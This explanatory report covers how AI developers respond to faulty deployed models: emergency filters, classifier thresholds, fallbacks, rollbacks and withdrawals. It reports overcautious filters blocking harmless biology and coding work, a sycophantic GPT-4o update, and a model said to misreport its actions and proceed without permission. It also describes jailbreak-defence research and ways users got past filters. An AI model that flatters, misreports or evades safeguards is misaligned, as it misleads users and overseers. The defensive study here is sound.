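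Testing helps when the tests can find the fault and someone acts on the result. Anthropic tested its word limits for weeks without finding the problem, and a broader set of tests then helped reveal it. Before the flattering GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but the company launched it because users who tried it had liked it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. More days of testing would not necessarily have helped in either case.

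The choice is easier when a company can remove something first and add something later. Disabling a bot or deleting a recent line generally has more predictable effects than giving a model a new instruction, which may change answers on subjects its writer never considered. Google turned off Gemini's pictures of people before it knew how to fix them, and xAI took Grok off X before it had identified the three old lines. Removal also has drawbacks. Harmless users of Gemini could not generate pictures of people for months, and a customer who urgently needs to know a safe dose may be worse off if the chatbot stops answering and offers no other help.

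A company can also start with a measure that is broader than necessary and refine it later. Anthropic defended this approach in August 2026, after releasing its Claude Fable 5 model with a very broad filter on biology. It argued that developing a more precise filter first would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. The argument is sound if the broad filter errs towards refusing, because most of its mistakes are then blocked questions rather than dangerous answers. But the delay would also have postponed Anthropic's own revenue, while the filter's imprecision affected people with harmless questions about biology.

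Shipping quickly caused a different problem with another of the same model's safeguards, which affected machine-learning research without telling users, so researchers could not know that it was affecting their results. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Anthropic said that keeping the safeguard invisible had let it ship quickly with very few false positives, but that this had been the wrong trade-off. When the company agreed in June to make the safeguard visible, it expected this fix to cause more false positives, because a visible safeguard is easier to evade and the filter would need to catch more. A fast measure may also miss the cause of the problem. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this was true of xAI's decision that January to limit Grok's image tool to paying users after a scandal over sexual deepfakes.

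A company that can't wait for full tests can still avoid patching everyone at once by releasing the change to a small share of users and watching what happens. After its trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before the company extends it. The pharmacy could give a new instruction about tone to one customer in twenty for an hour. If it tested a dosing fix that way, the other nineteen would go on receiving wrong doses, so it would do better to block dose questions for everyone first and then try the repaired version on a few customers.

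## What does an emergency filter stop, and what else does it block?

To block dose questions, the pharmacy's software must first recognise them. The fastest way is a keyword rule, which compares each message with a list of words or patterns. A list containing "dose" and "how many tablets" would miss "is it OK to take three?" and would block a customer's request for a pill box with a compartment for each dose.

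A classifier handles unexpected wording better. It scores each text by how likely it is to be harmful, and the software blocks everything that scores above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier has learned from many labelled examples, it can recognize "is it OK to take three?" as a question about dose.

Either kind of filter can check questions, replies or both. An input filter stops a bad request before the model processes it, but misses innocent questions that lead to harmful answers. An output filter can catch those answers, but it has to work quickly because many chat products show a reply while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that updates a score after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. The software stops the reply as soon as the score passes a threshold.

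After a block, the user may get a fixed refusal message or an answer from a fallback model. The software can also erase any part of the reply already on the screen, though the user may have read it by then. Errors in the software around the classifier can let flagged text reach the user. During one test by Sharma and colleagues, a mistake let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

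### The names that ended a conversation

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not finish an answer about "David Mayer". When asked who he was, the chatbot started to reply, stopped, erased its text and showed an error message, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the chat ended whenever a prompt contained the name. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more names and attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule in the software around the model.

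One of the three was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica suggests that the first of the name rules may date from then. The rule stopped one specific falsehood quickly enough to meet a legal deadline. It was still running about eighteen months later, so what may have begun as an emergency filter had become part of the product.

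OpenAI never explained the other names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* accused the Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, of presenting speculation as knowledge. Edwards replied that the filter and its purpose were known. Edwards has a good case for Hood, but the reasons for blocking most of the others are inferred, in some cases from complaints they had made about ChatGPT. As for David Mayer, OpenAI first mentioned privacy, then said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and removed the block.

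The rule blocked any mention of a man's name, not only lies about him. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list, and everyone else who shared the name had the same problem. Outsiders could also trigger the rule deliberately. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in barely legible type inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. The rule did not affect the API (Willison, 2024), so it did not protect Hood in products that other businesses had built on OpenAI's models.

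### Rare harm among millions of requests

A classifier is less crude than a list of names, but it can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The filter would stop 990 harmful requests and miss 10, but it would also block about 500,000 harmless ones.

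The filter blocks about 505 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Harmless requests are so much more common that a tiny share of them outnumbers all the harmful ones, so this happens even though both error rates look small. A block is therefore very weak evidence against the user, since about 99.8% of blocked requests are harmless.

The company can move the threshold. If it blocks only texts with very high scores, it spares more harmless users and misses more harm. If it lowers the threshold, it does the reverse. These figures are invented too, but the pattern is typical:

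| Threshold | Share of harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.05% | 900 | 50,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 0.5% | 990 | 500,000 |
| Low | 99.9% | 3% | 999 | 3,000,000 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 450,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each harmful one stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops only nine more harmful requests and blocks roughly 278,000 more harmless ones for each. No company would block that many harmless requests to prevent an insult, but it might if the nine harmful requests could help someone make a weapon.

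Changing the threshold can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both in an emergency, the company must quickly get a classifier that better distinguishes harmful texts from harmless ones.

### Training a filter quickly

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how fast a filter could learn to stop a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. They assumed that no defence would hold for ever, so a developer should watch for successful attacks and block each new kind soon after it appears. One attack gives a filter very little to learn from, so they had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on the observed attack and trained the filter on those together with harmless queries.

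The researchers tried this on six kinds of attack, with a single observed example of each. Retraining a classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. Pattern-matching rules, which a language model wrote and refined automatically, cut it by a factor of more than 15. When the researchers altered the attacks, the classifier still achieved a fifteenfold reduction, but the rules lost much more of their effect. Without the variations on the observed examples, an average of 12% of attacks got past the retrained classifier, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of variations.

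Every method in the experiment increased refusals of harmless queries, though the retrained classifier added the fewest. It may add more in public use, because Peng and colleagues drew the harmless training queries and the harmless test queries from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The models they protected, GPT-4o and two small open ones, are also now old. A more lasting limit is that somebody has to notice a successful attack before the filter can be retrained on it. The researchers accept that this is inadequate where a single harmful reply could do substantial damage.

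Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, started from written rules instead of observed attacks. Their "constitution" lists permitted subjects, such as school chemistry and common medications, and restricted ones, such as how to acquire or purify controlled chemicals. A language model writes example requests and replies for each rule, and other software translates, paraphrases and disguises them. The developer then trains one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on these examples. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples. The permitted subjects matter as much as the restricted ones, because the classifiers use them to learn what not to block.

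Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past the prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none found a method that drew out detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which would be 44 million requests a day at the hypothetical service.

For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, the researchers lengthened the list of permitted subjects and used a smaller model for the classifiers. They also tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. This version blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The refusal figure comes from a sample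 of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals. The rise was more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

### Making the classifier cheaper

In an emergency, a filter that adds a quarter to the computing bill is hard to apply to all traffic at short notice. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first introduced an "exchange classifier", which costs more to run but reads the question and reply together. The older output classifier read only the reply, and some harmful replies look innocent without the question.

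They then offset the added computing by using two stages. A fast first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one uses only a little more computing and doesn't by itself lead to a refusal.

The first stage of the final version is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Because the model produces these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word could not get a whole reply flagged. In use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the software combines the two scores, giving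 the probe's slightly more weight.

| System | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. The evidence for better protection is weaker. The last row reflects one weakness in about 198,000 attempts and the row above it five in 569,000, a difference that could easily be chance. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but the older design refused only 0.073% when they rebuilt it for this comparison. They measured the final version in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, running it alongside Claude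 Sonnet 4.5. At the invented service, a 0.05% rate would still block 50,000 requests a day.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Six months later, many users of a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, ran into its filters far more often than that. One reason is that the refusal rate depends on how much the developer decides to block as well as on the technology, and Anthropic decided to block a great deal.

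Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifier blocks some computer security requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Anthropic wants to stop both dangerous and ambiguous requests, but a classifier set to block only those would let some ambiguous ones through by mistake. With the margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that was unlikely to be dangerous.

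Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and blocked almost all questions about biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist typed "What is protein?" the day after the launch on 9 June 2026 and was switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that standard cancer terms set off the filter, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would involve a switch to its weaker model Claude Opus 4.8.

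Independent testers recorded higher rates, though their tests contain more science than ordinary use does. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. Artificial Analysis saw a switch on about 8% of tasks, and the organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI scored the model once with answers from Opus 4.8 included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. An average can hide this disruption because the false positives fall mostly on people in a few fields.

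### The classifier added in July

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US export-control order, and brought it back on 1 July with an additional classifier that targets a technique Amazon researchers had used to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company admitted it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. It said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

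The 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to harmful requests in general, and it comes from the company that built the filter. The benefit may also be modest, because the blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The new classifier mainly kept users of the technique away from the stronger model, in case they could have used that model to take the technique further.

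Developers noticed the drawbacks immediately. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* quotes Rob Hallam as writing that users were getting "a weaker version". A group called BridgeMind repeated its coding tests and said that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and its score for restructuring code from 73.6 to 38.4. It blamed the filter for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified these results, and the switch alone can't easily explain them unless Opus 4.8 does that badly by itself or the group counted some blocked tasks as failures. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, mentions further complaints about restricted coding and about basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives over the following weeks.

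### Sending blocked requests to another model

A fallback model makes a false positive less harmful, because a programmer with a harmless question gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic's own apps switch to the fallback automatically. Businesses that use the API have to set it up, or their users get a refusal. Anthropic's guide for those businesses, *Refusals and fallback*, describes several complications with this arrangement.

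The filter can block a reply partway through. If the product shows text as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen, so two models may write one answer. If the product waits for the complete reply, the software discards the first model's part and the fallback model starts over.

A switch to the fallback model can also outlast the request that caused it. For about an hour, the software may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, which avoids paying for attempts on the main model that would probably fail again. After a mistaken block, however, this can leave a user with the weaker model even for ordinary questions.

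The fallback model also needs enough capacity. If it is overloaded, or if the business has reached its usage limit for that model, the software returns the refusal without attempting the switch. Anthropic advises businesses to plan for the number of refusals they expect, which is difficult in an emergency, when a developer may broaden a filter overnight and send a surge of requests to the fallback model. The fallback may also have its own filters. Anthropic's safety classifiers now cover models from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, including Opus 5, which has since become a fallback for Fable 5.

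Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, even when the model has written nothing, to discourage people from probing its safeguards on a large scale. It charges for requests blocked under its rules on biology, developing rival AI models and extracting the model's reasoning, but not for those blocked under its rules on computer security. As of September 2026, Anthropic said it chose the categories where it measured few false positives. This suggests that the security filter was still blocking a good deal of harmless work more than two months after Fable 5's return.

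### Narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on 7 August, about two months after launch. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should notice the largest change.

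An 85% reduction could come from a better classifier or just from a more permissive threshold. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally blocks harmful requests and research with dangerous uses, but it published no figures for what the old and new versions miss. A real improvement is plausible because the rewritten rules give the classifier information about harmless biology, which changing the threshold could not do.

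Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic does this on purpose because the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon, and it acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A vaccine researcher with a harmless question about growing a virus would get the weaker model, and Anthropic may not count this as a false positive, because the classifier followed its rules.

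## When does returning to an earlier model version work?

Filters and prompt changes leave the faulty model running. If an update introduced the fault, restoring the previous version is often better. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot quoted safe doses correctly until Tuesday, when the developer updated the model. Returning to Monday's version should bring back the correct doses, even if nobody yet knows what went wrong in the update.

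### Snapshots, aliases and staged rollout

Developers can roll back a model because retraining produces a new set of weights and doesn't have to overwrite the old one. They can keep as many of these sets, called snapshots, as they like.

Software that calls a model can name a dated snapshot, which is called pinning, or an alias, which the developer points at whichever snapshot is current. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when OpenAI improved GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, it immediately put the new version into ChatGPT and behind the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", and planned to add a dated model to the API some weeks later. A business that used the alias got the new version without doing anything. If the update had been faulty, OpenAI could have pointed the alias back at the old snapshot, again without the business having to act.

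A staged rollout, like the gradual releases Anthropic promised after its trouble with Claude Code, leaves most users on the old version if an update goes wrong. But a rare fault may not show up among the few users who get the update first. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers 2,000 dose questions a day, and an update makes it give a wrong dose once in 200 answers. If 5% of customers get the update for one day, the new version answers about 100 questions, and there is a 61% chance that it gets them all right.

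### What the developer must have kept

To return to an earlier model version, a developer needs both the old weights and enough chips to run them. Each of Anthropic's models runs on tens of chips or more, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), and a developer that has released a new version will want to use the old version's chips for it. To go back, it has to load the old weights onto those chips while the service keeps answering users. Keeping both versions running makes a rollback much faster but ties up expensive hardware.

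Developers don't keep old versions in service for long. OpenAI retires older models from ChatGPT partly to serve newer ones better. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that in November 2026 the company set that date while it was still rolling out GPT-6.2, which some users considered inferior. A return may still be possible after a model is retired from ChatGPT, since OpenAI has often kept such models available in the API. But a model that serves a few businesses may not have enough chips allocated to it to run a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people.

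The old version may also not work well with the current prompts, tools and filters, because engineers adjust these to suit each new model. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, for example, it also stopped the model using canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, in favour of blocks within the chat. If the new version had misbehaved, OpenAI might have had to restore canvas as well as the old model. Similarly, a linear probe, the first-stage classifier described in the previous section, is trained on one model's internal numbers, so it may misclassify replies from another version. A developer that rolls back the model without its matching probe could remove one fault and let other harmful replies through.

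### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its flattering update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It did not publicise the change because it expected users to notice little. In the release note, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and called the model "more proactive".

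Over the weekend, users shared screenshots of absurd praise from ChatGPT. One Reddit user wrote that it had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would follow (MacRumors, *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update*, 2025). By late Tuesday everyone had it (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update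 that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025).

The GPT‑4o rollback took only about one of the five days between the first release and the last user's return to the old version. OpenAI says it spent that day keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults. That pace seems reasonable for a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The prompt change could reach users sooner than the rollback, but it could only weaken the flattery, while the rollback would remove the update responsible for it. OpenAI had little reason to choose between them, because it could delete the new instructions once the old model was back. Willison describes the prompt change as a temporary fix for the period before then. OpenAI says the change was meant to mitigate much of the harm, but has published no measurement of its effect. For anyone repeating this sequence, deleting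 the instructions matters because wording strong enough to restrain the flattery might make the restored model curt.

### How the update passed its tests

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, had expert staff use the model, ran safety tests, and held a trial with a small number of users. None of these checks measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon, but a flattering model harms users who have no bad intent. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their tests were not yet part of the release process.

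The trial with users was an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others get the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how people used the model, and which of two replies they preferred. People tend to like being agreed with, so a flattering model does well on these measures.

OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating to train the update. In this stage of training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both depended on what users liked at that moment. A trial that asked people a month later whether the advice had been good might have produced a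 different result, though it would have delayed the release.

The expert testers who had sensed a problem were worried about tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when it had evidence of them but no precise measurement.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued with a task without asking permission. No users depended on the model, so OpenAI did not have to return them to an earlier version.

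Faults that software can count are easier to detect. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve reply length, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI did not say what the flagged content was. Two months earlier, the company had no comparable alarm for flattery, so it relied on complaints.

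### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Returning to an earlier model version doesn't fix a problem that the model didn't cause. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic had not changed any model's weights, and it eventually traced the complaints to three faults in the machines and software that run its models.

The earliest was a routing error that began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later ones sent there too. Some people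 therefore had a bad experience all day while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and Claude began to put stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies or make obvious errors in code.

The last fault was in how the software finds the most probable next tokens. On one type of chip, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method that occasionally returned completely wrong results. A workaround for another bug had accidentally hidden this fault since December 2024. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and deleted the workaround because they believed they had removed the cause of the other bug.

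| Fault | Introduced | What Anthropic did | Time until the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Repaired the routing | 30 days, and 44 until the repair reached every platform |
| Stray characters | 25 August | Reversed the configuration change | 8 days |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 26 August | Reversed the new code, one model at a time | 9 days for Claude Haiku 3.5, 17 for Claude Opus 3 |

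Anthropic spent most of this time finding the faults. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It had also tried changes on small "canary" groups first, but had not noticed the problem there. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change, which had seemed routine.

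Anthropic reversed the changes at different times for different models. Opus 4.1 was back to normal after 56.5 hours, according to the company notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, but stray characters kept appearing in Sonnet 4's replies for another five days. Anthropic had already declared the Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 problems resolved on 9 September (Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). Three days later it found a problem in Opus 3 too (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). It reversed the token-selection code for Sonnet 4 as well, but only as a precaution, because engineers could not reproduce the bug there.

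For the token fault, rolling back the code worked before anyone fully understood the bug, presumably because it restored the workaround. Anthropic fully fixed the bug separately by replacing the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Switching users to an older model might have failed. The token fault also hit Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, which were older than Sonnet 4, because they ran on the same new code. The stray characters never appeared on Amazon's or Google's platforms, which offered the same models, and this was a better clue to the cause. If the same snapshot behaves well on one platform and badly on another, the responder should suspect the software around it, although the comparison needs many replies because they vary by chance.

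### Reversals in 2026

Two reversals in 2026 also left the model weights unchanged. In one case, OpenAI deliberately shortened two of the thinking times that users could choose for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January, and accidentally shortened a third, "Extended". It restored the Extended setting on 4 February.

The other was the reversal of the changes to Claude Code described earlier, which did not affect the underlying weights either (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). The word limits could easily have misled a responder, because Anthropic released them together with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. A programmer who got worse code that week might well have blamed the new model and gone back to Opus 4.6, but the instruction to limit words was making Opus 4.6 worse too.

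### Flaws that survive the return

The previous version may have the same fault in a milder form. Altman complained in April 2025 that "the last couple of" updates to GPT-4o had made it too flattering, Engadget reported, but OpenAI removed only the latest. The version it restored, probably that of 27 March, may have been one of those he meant. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced" and said it was still testing new fixes, including changes to training and system prompts. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but this evidence suggests it only contained the wider problem. Users also lost whatever the April update had improved.

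Sometimes the older version has a different fault. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures in OpenAI's own tests. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Returning to the 7 October version would recover some accuracy but bring back some flattery. Returning to the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would reduce accuracy, since it made more errors than either later version. The 7 October version looks like the better choice for health questions, but flattery can also endanger a patient, and OpenAI published no comparison showing how much the update reduced it.

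Saved memory can carry a problem across versions. ChatGPT can use earlier conversations when it writes a reply, and OpenAI found that this sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so. That finding did not concern the period after the rollback, but the same mechanism would work then. Suppose the man with the café plan talked to the flattering chatbot on Saturday, and the software saved a note that he had a brilliant plan and was ready to commit his pension. On Wednesday the restored model would read the note and might treat the plan as settled. An unfinished conversation presents a similar risk, because the restored model would continue from text full of the faulty version's praise. The developer could delete notes from the faulty days or ask users to start new conversations, but either step would also discard useful information.

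### Pinning and missed corrections

A business that pins a snapshot misses good updates to the model as well as faulty ones. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began updating GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT to better recognise signs of mental and emotional distress and direct people to crisis services where appropriate. A counselling app pinned to an earlier snapshot would not have received the new weights, so any flaws in how it responded to suicidal users would have remained.

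Pinning a product to one model version doesn't prevent every change in its behavior. Willison pointed out that Anthropic does not change a released model's weights without changing its version number. The faults of August 2025 still reached its users. Some safety corrections can also reach a pinned product without a change to the model's weights. For example, a developer can tighten a filter on its own servers and apply it to old snapshots as well as new ones.

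The pharmacy could reasonably pin its chatbot to one model snapshot and test each new snapshot on a few hundred dose questions before switching to it. But if nobody runs the tests, a pin that protects customers from an untested update for a week may be exposing them to a known fault a year later.

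## What happens when a model is withdrawn from everyone?

A pinned snapshot works only while the developer keeps hosting it. In a withdrawal, the developer removes a model from all or nearly all users, and customers can't bring it back by changing a setting in their software. Because this stops all of the hosted model's replies, useful as well as harmful, the responder doesn't need to understand the fault first.

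Two early withdrawals caused little disruption. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a Twitter chatbot, 16 hours after its release because of its toxic posts. In 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither model had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

O'Brien and colleagues expect withdrawal to become harder as more people use models, and use them for more sensitive work. Shutting down a model can break the software that customers have built on it, and in some industries it could cost lives. Customers, shareholders and perhaps regulators would then press the developer to keep the model running. A cautious company might also lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime can add to the pressure, so the researchers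 advise developers to write in an exception for emergencies.

A large number of users is not enough to support the argument, because a faulty model with ten times as many users can also do ten times as much harm. The argument is stronger for sensitive uses. Customers can phone the pharmacist if the pharmacy's chatbot is withdrawn, but withdrawing a service that has no substitute may do more harm than its occasional mistakes. Tay and Galactica are only weak evidence for the prediction, because both were experiments that their owners could easily do without.

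### The order of 12 June 2026

Claude Fable 5 had far more users when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026. The company had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive computer security.

On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns with the White House that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found the method. For about 24 hours, senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the problem was limited and fell well short of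 a full jailbreak.

The government then sent Anthropic an order in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter's main requirement, that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", including those inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

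### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order did not require it to cut off Americans in the United States.

Geoblocking would not have met the requirement. A user's internet address gives a rough location, but it cannot distinguish an American in Ohio from a French citizen in the same town. Email addresses and payment cards don't establish citizenship either. Anthropic could have asked all its users for passports, but checking them would have taken much longer than an evening. The ban also covered the company's own foreign employees.

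Business customers made the problem harder. If the pharmacy chain had built its chatbot on Fable 5, a Canadian shopper who asked it about a painkiller might count as a foreign national using the model, and Anthropic would not know who she was. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, warns that the controls could cover indirect use by foreign employees and contractors.

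A short list of approved users is much easier to check. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, but Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, stayed unavailable until the government lifted the controls on both models. Even a short list carries some risk, because attackers could break into approved customers' accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, the company cuts off its pre-approved customers too for this reason.

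### What users and customers saw

People could still use Fable 5 for more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, wrote at 9:01 p.m. Eastern time that it was still working for him on Claude's website and in Claude Code. He then ran a script that sent the model a short greeting through the API about once a minute. The last successful reply came just before 9:58, and the next attempt, at 9:59, failed.

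NDTV reports that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, but not when the 90 minutes began. If they began with the letter, Willison still had access for about three hours after the deadline. His log covers only one account, so other customers may have lost the model earlier or later. The log is still useful for estimating how quickly a model can be withdrawn, because Anthropic had strong legal reasons to hurry.

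The script received an error message that Fable 5 was unavailable, with a recommendation to use Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had left running. A person could switch models in seconds, but a program without a fallback already in place would have stopped working.

Some businesses may not have known that they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to search their sales tools, code-management systems and other software for direct and indirect calls to the model. An integration that automatically adopts the latest model could have switched to Fable 5 within three days of its launch and then lost it, without anyone in the business choosing it. The firm also advised customers to check whether their fallback settings pointed to one of the suspended models.

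Switching to Opus 4.8 could get a service running again before it was ready for use. A bank, for example, might have promised its clients that it would validate any model before using it on their data. Greenberg Traurig recommended checking such commitments first, and recording when access to Fable 5 ended and which model replaced it.

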